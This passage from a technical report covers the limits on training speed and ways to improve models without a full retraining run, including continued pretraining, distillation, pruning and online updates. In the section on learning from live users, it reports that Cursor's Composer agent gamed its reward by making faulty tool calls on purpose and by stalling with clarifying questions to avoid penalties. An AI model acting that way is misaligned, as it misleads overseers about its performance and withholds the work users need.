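$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m}$$

of the time. With eight stages and eight pieces, that is 47%. With 64 pieces it falls to 10%. Better schedules can remove the idle time almost entirely, but they too need many pieces, so this method works best with a large batch.

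All these methods require chips to exchange data. As a developer divides the same step among more chips, each chip has less arithmetic to do, but the amount of data it exchanges falls more slowly. Eventually the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Adding chips still shortens the run at that point, but each chip spends more of its time waiting.

Beyond that is a harder limit, latency, the short delay before any result is ready. Even a very small matrix multiplication takes a few microseconds on a chip, and sending the result to another chip takes a few more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate the shortest possible run as

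$$T_{\min} = \frac{80\,N\,L\,t}{b}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $L$ is the number of blocks of layers, $t$ is the delay for one matrix multiplication and $b$ is the batch size in tokens. Each block has two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least $4Lt$. The model trains on 20 tokens per weight, which requires $20N/b$ steps. Multiplying the minimum time per step by the number of steps gives the formula.

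Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks, a delay of 9 microseconds and a batch of 4 million tokens, so each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 400 billion weights needs 2 million steps, which take at least two hours. Llama 3.1 405B took 89 days to train. It used more than 20 tokens per weight, but that accounts for very little of the difference, so latency is clearly not what makes current runs last for months.

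The limits matter for much larger models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, in a three-month run, chips start to lose much of their efficiency above about $2\times10^{28}$ operations, and that latency makes such a run impossible above about $2\times10^{31}$. In 2024, the lower figure was about two hundred times the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that developers might reach it in about three years, with training computation growing four- to fivefold a year.

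Both limits are proportional to the square of the run's length. In a third of the time, a developer can train a model with at most a third as many weights. That model needs a third as much data, so the run uses a ninth of the computation. The table applies this rule to shorter runs.

| Length of run | Efficiency falls above | Impossible above |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $2\times10^{28}$ operations | $2\times10^{31}$ operations |
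| One month | $2\times10^{27}$ | $2\times10^{30}$ |
| One week | $1\times10^{26}$ | $1\times10^{29}$ |
| One day | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | $2.5\times10^{27}$ |

If computation grew 4.2-fold a year, one-month runs would start losing efficiency about a year and a half before three-month runs did. A laboratory pretraining a new model every month would therefore have to accept smaller models sooner.

A run of $10^{26}$ operations, about five times as large as GPT-4's, could finish in a week without losing much efficiency, but it would need nearly 500,000 H100 chips running at 35% of peak speed. With 100,000 chips, it would take about 33 days. At this scale, the number of chips a laboratory has, or is willing to use for one run, limits training speed more than the serial steps do. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can shorten the run only by taking chips from other work or by training with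 less computation.

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, because the calculation squares any error in the batch size, the depth of the model or the delay. They are also optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and in leaving out some parts of the network. A developer who trains a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per weight also needs more serial steps for the same computation.

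The assumption about batches may be too pessimistic. K2-Horizon's batch was about eight times as large as the 4 million tokens in the calculation. In a model of the same depth, a batch that size would raise both limits about 70-fold. In their full simulation, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume the critical batch grows as training computation to the power $1/6$ (about 0.17). With an exponent of 0.33, which DeepSeek reported for the batches of an early model, the efficiency limit for a three-month run rises to about $3\times10^{33}$ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic. Zhang and colleagues' measurement falls between the two, at about 0.24. They measured an exponent of 0.47 for model size, and computation grows as the square of model size when model and data grow together.

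### Training repeatedly on the same data

This section has so far assumed that every batch contains new text. But the supply of good human-written text grows slowly, so a developer with enough chips may have to use the same text many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) studied how this repetition affects the best batch size.

Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same billion tokens until they stopped improving on text kept out of training. In the first set of experiments, the best batch size was around 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens for all three models. Public training runs for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences. For the largest model, going from 512 sequences to 64 cut the error on held-out text from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the number of useful passes through the data from 8 to 20.

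Small batches probably help because their noise makes it harder for the model to memorise the training text. The benefit has a limit, since with only 16 sequences per batch the largest model fitted its training text better but did worse on new text. Still, the best batch was several times smaller than the standard formulas for fresh data would give, and a smaller batch requires more steps and leaves less work to split across chips in parallel.

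Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. The model would come close to its lowest error after about 214 passes through the text, with batches of 1,536 sequences. That would take 340 million steps, or 22.6 years at 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 H100 chips.

In Min's simulation, using eight times as many chips to divide the work within each step makes the run 3.75 times as fast, so that it lasts six years. On existing machines, dividing the work further would not help, even though each step would still take about 0.56 seconds. That is over 150 times the latency limit of 3.6 milliseconds calculated from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures. The limit counts only fixed delays, while the simulation includes the time H100s take to do the arithmetic and exchange data.

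Min calls these figures illustrative. The model is nearly 50 times larger than any in the experiments, and the text is over 3,000 times longer. A laboratory would also stop before 22 years and accept a worse model, because methods improve so quickly that runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile.

The best batch size also depends on the deadline. When the 1.5-billion-weight model had time for only about 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest error. When it had four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips did better. So once a developer is short of text, using a larger batch to fill every available chip can make the model worse, even if the run has to finish by a fixed date.

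Better training methods may ease this conflict. Min lowered the error by repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass and by changing how training handles the weights that represent words. For the two smaller models, these changes also raised the best batch size from 64 sequences to 128, probably because they made the noise of small batches matter less. Min also tried adding artificial noise to large batches and letting groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their weights. Neither helped clearly and consistently.

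### Raising the limits

The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change to the weights, strongly affects how large a batch is useful. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to the gradient. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found that SGD's critical batch was close to a single sequence. Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of the change for each weight, continued to benefit from much larger batches.

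Newer optimizers may allow even larger batches. *MERIT* (2025) describes one designed for large batches. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, averaged 46.7% on a set of tests when trained with it at 6,000 sequences per batch. The same model averaged 46.6% when trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, at 480 sequences per batch. If the two runs used the same amount of data, the larger batch cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.5. But laboratories now train models hundreds of times larger, and the gain may not hold for them.

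*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) tests methods that use the curvature of the error as well as the slope that ordinary optimizers use. Curvature helps predict how the slope will change as the weights move. Gauss-Newton, a second-order method, reached a chosen error in 54 steps. SOAP, which uses some approximate curvature information, needed about 290, and Muon, another recent optimizer, needed about 860. AdamW and Muon gained almost nothing from batches above 40 million tokens, while SOAP and Gauss-Newton ran with batches of 240 million.

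However, fewer steps do not necessarily mean a shorter run. If a Gauss-Newton step took 16 times as long as a Muon step, the whole advantage would disappear. Calculating the full curvature of a large network is normally impractical, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt whether second-order methods will ever suit the largest training runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, similarly warns that an optimizer that can handle large batches is useful only if it reaches a lower error for the same time, data or computation.

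An older case suggests that some large-batch optimizers let training reach the critical batch but don't raise it. The LAMB optimizer cut the training time of BERT, an early language model, from three days to 76 minutes with batches of up to 4 million tokens. *Power Lines* (2025) estimates that the critical batch for that run was about 12 million tokens. LAMB's developers had reported no further speed-up when they doubled the batch to 16.8 million tokens. *Power Lines* attributes the limit to additional examples in a batch becoming mostly redundant beyond a certain point. The gains from SOAP and Gauss-Newton suggest that this point depends partly on the optimizer, though it probably can't rise indefinitely.

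Developers can also make models wider and shallower. The latency limit is proportional to $(b/L)^2$, so halving the number of blocks raises the largest feasible run fourfold. Zhang and colleagues found that widening a model affects the critical batch size in much the same way as deepening it, so a wider model should be able to use equally large batches. It is much less certain how much quality a very shallow model would lose.

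Better hardware helps most when it both cuts delays and speeds up data transfer. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, cutting all delays tenfold raised the efficiency limit for a three-month run from $2\times10^{28}$ to $10^{29}$ operations. Linking every chip at the speed now available only within a small group raised it to $4\times10^{29}$. Doing both raised it to $5\times10^{31}$. But at September 2024 rental prices, even a run of $10^{30}$ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars, so developers could run out of money long before reaching that limit.

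## Building on an existing model instead of training from scratch

Developers who can't make a pretraining run much shorter can sometimes avoid one by reusing an existing model, which already holds much of what a new model would take weeks or months to learn. There are four main ways to do this. Continued pretraining trains the model on more text. Mid-training adds a short stage of training on selected data between pretraining and post-training. Distillation trains one model on another model's outputs. Growth and pruning turn a trained network into a larger or smaller one.

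### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining means training a saved checkpoint further on new data. The training procedure is the same as in the original run, except that developers often raise the learning rate again and mix in some of the old data, a practice called replay. The result is usually a model of the same size and design with updated weights.

*TiC-LM* (2025) tests whether such updates can replace regular retraining. The benchmark supplies 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, totaling up to 2.9 trillion tokens. With suitable learning rates and replay, a continually updated model predicted text almost as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation.

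The Chinese company DeepSeek has used continued pretraining on a much larger scale. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.788 million chip-hours according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). That would take 58 days on 2,000 chips. For V3.1, DeepSeek used 840 billion tokens to extend the context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, according to *Olmo 3*.

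In the next version, V3.2, DeepSeek changed part of the network itself: attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the switch to sparse attention, in which a small added component, the indexer, selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. The developers first froze the V3.1 base model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps, to predict which tokens the full attention relied on. They then turned on sparse attention and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps.

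Together, the two stages used 946 billion tokens, or 6.4% of the original 14.8 trillion. If each token took as much compute as in the original run, this would take less than four days on 2,000 chips. It may have taken longer, because the training sequences were 128,000 tokens long. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance on short or long tasks. The change was meant to reduce the compute needed to process long texts, which also helps with reinforcement learning on long tasks.

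### Mid-training

Ai2 mid-trained its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on some of its best web pages and scientific papers, along with mathematics and programming problems, examples of step-by-step reasoning, and instructions with good responses. It trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and then averaged their weights.

This took about 1.5 days, including the evaluations, compared with about 44.5 days for the first stage of pretraining. The model's average score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on mathematics and from 29.8 to 39.7 on programming. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it rose from 71.7 to 76.9. Averaging the two copies' weights contributed to the mathematics gain, since the copies had scored 66.8 and 65.4 separately.

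The 1.5 days don't include the time Ai2 spent choosing the data, which involved testing five candidate mixes. Such large gains also depend on gaps in the pretraining. Mid-training is very effective at teaching a model to solve mathematics problems if the model has already read a lot of mathematics but seen few worked solutions. A second round with similar data would probably add much less.

### Forgetting and diminishing returns

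Training on new data can overwrite what a model learned before. After mid-training, Ai2 trained the same model for about a day on a mix with many long documents. This training extended the model's context length from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Two-thirds of the data came from the mid-training mix, but the mathematics score still fell from 69.7 to 61.4. The programming score didn't change, and the MMLU score fell by only 0.7 points.

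Replay reduces the damage. In an earlier trial with 10 billion tokens, a mix with 66% long documents lowered the average score on a set of ordinary tests by 2.5 points, and a mix with 34% lowered it by 0.8. But more replay leaves less room for new material. Ai2 found a similar trade-off between subjects during mid-training. Compared with the final mix, a mix without question-answering and instruction data raised the mathematics score from 57.3 to 60.8 but lowered the general question-answering score from 73.1 to 65.9.

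Even on the new data itself, further training helps less if the base model has already had a lot of training. In more than 450 runs with small models, Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the error on held-out text follows

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E,$$

where $D_1$ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining and $D_2$ the number in the later stage. $E$ is the error that no amount of training can remove, and the other letters stand for positive constants. A larger $D_1$ gives the later stage a better start, but it also weakens the effect of each further increase in $D_2$.

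Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error above $E$ falls as $D_2^{-0.10}$ after one pretraining run and as $D_2^{-0.05}$ after a much longer one. Ten times as much new data then removes 21% of that error in the first case and 11% in the second. Liew and Kato found that longer pretraining reduced the benefit of new data in this way for code and mathematics data, with and without replay, and when they enlarged the model between stages. The formula can't hold for extremely long pretraining, since it would eventually predict that new data makes the model worse.

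A model can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) repeatedly trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on eight languages in turn. At regular intervals, they copied each model and trained the copy on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, to measure how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, and the largest model's average error while learning it fell by more than 1.5%. Eventually, though, every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly.

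Larger models reached this point later. Across the eight models, it came after about

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, this gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion. These figures are consistent with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report, that study found worse fine-tuning results for models with 1 billion weights after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but no consistent effect at 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens.

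The same formula gives about 255 trillion tokens for a model with 400 billion weights, far more than the 15.1 trillion in K2-Horizon's main run. This figure extrapolates from eight models less than a thousandth of that size, two of which fit the curve poorly. Still, the largest models will probably run into forgetting and diminishing returns long before they become slower to learn.

### Distillation

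Distillation trains a model, called the student, to match the next-token probabilities that an already trained model, called the teacher, produces on a body of text. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually came next, whereas the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. If the next word in a sentence is "sofa", for example, the teacher's probabilities may show that "chair" was nearly as likely. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, so it is cheaper to run.

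*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training for models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. For the same computation, distillation gave a better student only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and if the computation used to train the student stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training always caught up. A developer who would have to train a teacher just to produce one student does better to train the small model directly.

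Using a teacher also takes computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes about two. Training a student with 8 billion weights therefore takes about 48 billion operations per token, and running a teacher with 400 billion weights to produce the probabilities takes another 800 billion. A developer can save the teacher's outputs and reuse them for several students, so the teacher has to process the training text only once.

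Busbridge and colleagues found that in distillation, a stronger teacher makes the student worse beyond a certain point, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Some students outperformed weaker teachers, but in the formula the researchers fitted, a student with unlimited size and data ends up exactly as good as its teacher. Distilling a laboratory's best model into smaller ones is therefore unlikely to produce a model that surpasses it, though cheaper models let the laboratory run more experiments.

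Distillation can also combine the results of separate training runs. For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one base model into specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained a single model on data the specialists produced. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this model did only slightly worse than the specialists in their own fields, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap. A laboratory can therefore run several weeks-long loops in parallel and merge the gains without pretraining again.

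### Growing and pruning networks

Model growth uses a trained network as the starting point for a larger one. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, tested a simple method that makes each layer wider:

$$\theta_{\text{large}} = 0.4\,G(\theta_{\text{small}}) + \varepsilon.$$

$G$ places the old weights in a larger grid and fills the rest with zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The noise lets the new units learn different things, and shrinking the old weights keeps them from dominating. The enlarged network does worse than the small one at first but recovers within a few steps.

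In tests with language models of up to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the size of an existing model was the most reliable choice. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch was just as fast. Growth had the largest advantage when the new model trained on fewer than 20 tokens per weight, and the advantage shrank with more data. Ai2 trained Olmo 3's larger model on about 170 tokens per weight, so growth might have helped very little. Mallik and colleagues say that developers rarely use growth for production models. Their comparison doesn't count the training of the small model, which is fair only if that model already exists.

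A developer can also plan the growth in advance and train a small network for most of the run before adding layers. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) gives the computation as

$$6B\big(\tau N_{\text{small}} + (T-\tau)N_{\text{large}}\big),$$

where $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $T$ the total number of steps, $\tau$ the step at which the network grows, and the two $N$s the numbers of weights. If the small network has a tenth of the weights and grows 80% of the way through, the run takes only 28% of the usual computation. However, it still has $T$ steps that must happen in order, and the saving is worthwhile only if the final model is about as good.

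Pruning does the reverse by removing the parts of a network that matter least, and further training repairs some of the damage. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares pruning an 8-billion-weight model to half its size with training the smaller model from scratch.

| Tokens used to train the smaller model | From scratch | Pruned from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 46.8% | 63.3% |
| 30 billion | 55.5% | 69.4% |

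Pruning has a large advantage in these average test scores, but the comparison doesn't count the computation already used to train the larger model on 200 billion tokens. That computation would be enough to train a model of the smaller size on about 400 billion tokens. As with distillation, the saving depends on already having the larger model.

Developers often combine pruning with distillation. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes an 8-billion-weight model made this way with 94 billion tokens, 40 times fewer than an earlier model of similar size needed when trained from scratch. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, repeatedly pruned its Mistral Small 3.1 model into a series of smaller ones, using the original as the teacher each time.

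How much a pruned model loses depends on what the developer removes. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Llama 3.1 8B roughly in half by either narrowing its layers or removing 16 of the 32. Even after 94 billion tokens of distillation, the version with fewer layers kept only 49% of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34% of its score on a programming test, according to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026). The pruned and original models also differed in their training data and post-training, so pruning may not explain the whole loss. But some reasoning probably depends on having many layers in sequence, which further training can't easily replace.

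### Which improvements need a new run

A network's weights work only with the calculations they were trained for. A developer can therefore add an improvement to an existing model if the change leaves most of those calculations intact.

| Improvement | Can an existing model take it on? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More recent text | Yes | *TiC-LM*: almost as good as retraining every two years |
| Better mathematics and programming | Yes, at some cost to other abilities | *Olmo 3*: large gains in 1.5 days |
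| Longer context | Yes, with some forgetting | *Olmo 3*: eight times the length in about a day |
| Cheaper attention | Yes, if it is close enough to the old design | *DeepSeek-V3.2*: 6.4% of the original tokens |
| A larger network | Up to about double, mainly for short training runs | Mallik and colleagues |
| A much larger network or a very different design | Usually needs a new run | Little evidence that old weights help |
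| A more efficient way of pretraining | Needs a new run for the full benefit | Helps only with training still to come |

Compatibility with old weights limits what developers can try. DeepSeek based its sparse attention on V3.1's existing attention design so that it could continue training that model. The last row of the table matters most over time. If a new method halves the computation needed for pretraining, a developer who applies it to a finished model can't recover the computation already spent. The developer can use the method only for further training, which brings smaller and smaller gains.

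There is little direct evidence on how often developers need to start over. DeepSeek kept building on its 2024 model, V3, until late 2025. The two main updates, V3.1 and V3.2, together used about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% as many as the original run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company then trained two new models, on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. The new models use a different form of sparse attention from V3.2 but the same kind of indexer, so the V3.2 update probably also served as a test for the new training runs.

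Ai2 also pretrained Olmo 3 from scratch, even though its design closely follows that of its predecessor, OLMo 2. The main changes were a different data mix, a longer context during pretraining, and attention that covers only nearby tokens in three out of four layers. Ai2 could perhaps have made all of these changes to the old model. The new base model with 32 billion weights scored 39.7 on programming, compared with 20.5 for its predecessor, but was about equal on general questions. Ai2 did not report how the old model would have scored with the same data, so the comparison doesn't show that starting from scratch was necessary.

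A rough calculation suggests that a full restart every one or two years is reasonable, even for a developer that makes good use of the shortcuts. If pretraining gets three times as efficient every year, as Epoch AI estimates, a new run can match a year-old base model with a third of the original computation, and a two-year-old one with a ninth. On the same chips, replacing a model that took 90 days to train would take 30 days after one year and 10 days after two. Rebuilding V3 after two years would take about as much computation as its two main updates did. This calculation probably overstates the case for restarting, because some of the progress comes from better data, which an old model can also use.

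Faster progress would make training from scratch more frequent. If efficiency doubled every month, a new run could match a three-month-old model with an eighth of the original computation, or in about 11 days instead of 90. A laboratory would then have good reason to pretrain again after a few months.

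## Updating a model's weights while it is in use

A model's weights normally stay fixed between training runs. Some methods instead update them while the model is in use. These updates take from seconds to hours, so they can be as fast as scaffold changes. If their gains kept adding up, a laboratory might not have to wait for the next training run to improve the model.

### What context, notes and weights can retain

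A language model can use new information in its context immediately, without any training, but the effect ends with the session. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, compares the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new long-term memories. Attention responds to every new token, but the feedforward layers, which hold knowledge from pretraining, don't change.

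Agents partly get around this by writing notes to a file and reading them in later sessions. Notes preserve exact wording, and an engineer can correct or delete them. However, the agent has to find and reread the right note each time, and some skills are hard to put into words. Knowledge in the weights can influence every answer without any searching, but it is stored imprecisely, and new training can overwrite it.

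| Where the information goes | Time to add it | What it retains well | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Seconds | Exact text during one session | Everything, when the session ends |
| Notes | Seconds | Facts and instructions across sessions | Anything the agent fails to look up |
| Weights | Seconds to hours, with the methods below | Skills and general patterns | Exact details and earlier knowledge |

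### Training on the task at hand

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to do well on average. Test-time training, as *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes it, treats each new case as a separate learning problem. It usually trains the already trained model further on that case before making a prediction. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper on image recognition. Before classifying an unlabelled image, the model was trained to predict how far the image had been rotated, which made it more accurate on corrupted images.

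*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that updates a model's weights while it works on an open problem in research or engineering. The method runs reinforcement learning on that single problem, such as making a piece of chip code faster. It starts from the open model gpt-oss-120b and makes 50 updates to a small set of added weights.

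For each update, a program first picks eight starting points from an archive of earlier solutions. It ranks each solution $s$ by

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the best score the search has reached from $s$, $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $n(s)$ counts how often the search has built on $s$ or its descendants, $T$ is the total number of times it has built on any solution, and $c$ is a constant. The rule favours good solutions but also gives neglected ones a chance. The model then makes 64 attempts from each starting point, 512 in all, and an automatic test scores them.

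The update itself differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims for a high average score. Here only the single best solution matters. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, each attempt gets the weight

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1,$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $G$ is the number of attempts from the same starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method favours the top scores. Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting the average, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, gives weights of -1.5, -0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, so the model learns from the two best attempts. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives -0.99, -0.94, -0.53 and +2.46, and only the best attempt becomes more likely.

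One problem takes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. At 40 tokens per second, an attempt that fills the model's context of about 32,000 tokens takes 14 minutes, so 50 updates in sequence would take about 11 hours. For the mathematics problems, the program from each attempt may also run for up to ten minutes, which could bring the total to 20 hours.

TTT-Discover's best result was for TriMul, an operation used in predicting protein structures. Its code took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. With fixed weights and the same number of attempts, the model's best code took 5,390 microseconds. But those attempts didn't build on earlier solutions, so the difference isn't due to training alone. OpenEvolve is a closer comparison, because it reuses earlier solutions but leaves the weights fixed. TTT-Discover beat it on all three mathematics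 problems where Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared them, though OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its attempts hit the length limit. On another piece of chip code, used to run DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did no better than the best human entry.

Only the solution from such a run remains useful, because the weights are tuned to one problem. A solution such as faster chip code can shorten later training runs, so TTT-Discover can contribute to a self-improvement loop without producing a generally better model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the compute the method needs by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, rather than the much larger model that writes the solutions.

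### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that aims for lasting changes in a model. The model writes its own training material, called a self-edit. In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights read a short passage and listed several implications of it. A program trained a small set of added weights on this list, then tested the model with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

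The model also learned to write better self-edits. It wrote five for each of 50 passages. The program tried each self-edit three times, kept the one for each passage that led to the most correct answers, and trained the model to write more like those 50. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly after two such rounds, along with the results of simpler methods.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
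|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and self-edits after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, even though the model could understand the passage when it was in context. Rewriting the passage helped much more, but the best result recovered only about a fifth of what the model had been missing. A saved copy of the passage would have worked better for looking up facts.

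Applying and testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round of training the model to write self-edits requires 750 such trials, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. Returns diminished after the second round.

Zweiger and colleagues also had a smaller model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it practised choosing them. They had picked eight test puzzles that could be solved with the right settings, so the result reflects the model's choice of settings more than its general puzzle-solving ability. Training on one puzzle took between half a minute and a few minutes.

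To measure forgetting, the researchers applied self-edits for eight passages one after another and retested the model on all the earlier passages after each one. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The experiment used no protection against forgetting, such as replay. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each self-edit and rejects it or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting. This protects old knowledge, but the model learns less from the edits that are rejected or scaled down.

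SEAL also needs a way to score each edit. In these experiments, every passage came with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, but then its own judgement would limit what it could learn.

### Networks whose parts change at different rates

SEAL adds updates to a network designed to stay fixed. Behrouz and colleagues instead propose a network, Hope, that keeps learning during use. It replaces the usual feedforward layers with a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million. The faster block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while the slower one keeps information for longer. Because the blocks form a loop, the network can partly recover knowledge that one of them has lost.

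Hope also learns part of its own update rule, so text it has already processed can affect how it learns from later text. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the design to images, found that training was unstable without controls on the size of these updates.

Behrouz and colleagues report promising results for Hope on learning new languages, answering questions about new texts and using long contexts. They describe these as tests of a concept, so it is unclear how well Hope would work at the size of the leading models. In their scheme, pretraining remains the slowest level of learning.

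### Learning from live users

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, already retrains models on its customers' reactions within hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, -0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

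$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but doesn't show that it got better at writing code.

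In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its programming agent. One cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own programming benchmark, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

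Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved model, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response time fell by 10.3%. The quality gains are small, but they come from real work, which simulated training tasks reproduce imperfectly, in part because users are especially hard to simulate.

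The model, Composer, also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a faulty tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this trend by monitoring the model's behaviour, rather than through its pre-release tests for regressions, and changed the reward. Otherwise, the model's rate of editing would have dropped sharply.

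Short cycles also depend on quick feedback. Users currently react to most edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users checking on them every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be more informative because it will cover complete results, but it will arrive later. A five-hour cycle can't use the outcome of a task that takes a day, though updates based on shorter tasks can continue.

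### Whether the gains accumulate

A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first update improves a model by 0.1%. If every later update adds another 0.1%, the model will be about 5.8 times as good after a year. If each gain is 1% smaller than the one before, the model will improve by only about 10% over the year. Frequent updates are therefore far more valuable if their gains don't shrink.

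There is little evidence that gains persist over repeated weight updates. SEAL's gains slowed after two rounds, and its later edits gradually damaged earlier ones. Cursor's figures don't show how much each checkpoint added. None of these experiments measures whether repeated updates make a model better at AI research.

A model may also become less able to learn over longer periods of training. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, programming and general questions in turn, and found that later tasks became only mildly harder to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a loss of this ability to learn, called plasticity, in much longer training on up to 1.9 trillion tokens. It also occurred when they mixed the languages from the start, so avoiding abrupt changes of subject doesn't prevent it. The affected networks had growing weights and inactive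 units, but the researchers found no single cause that a developer could fix.

If a model trained on 5 billion new tokens every five hours, this loss would start, by their formula, after about one year for a model with 7 billion weights and about 29 years for one with 400 billion. This is a very rough extrapolation, especially since the formula comes from ordinary text prediction, not reinforcement learning.

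### Whether updates can replace a new base model

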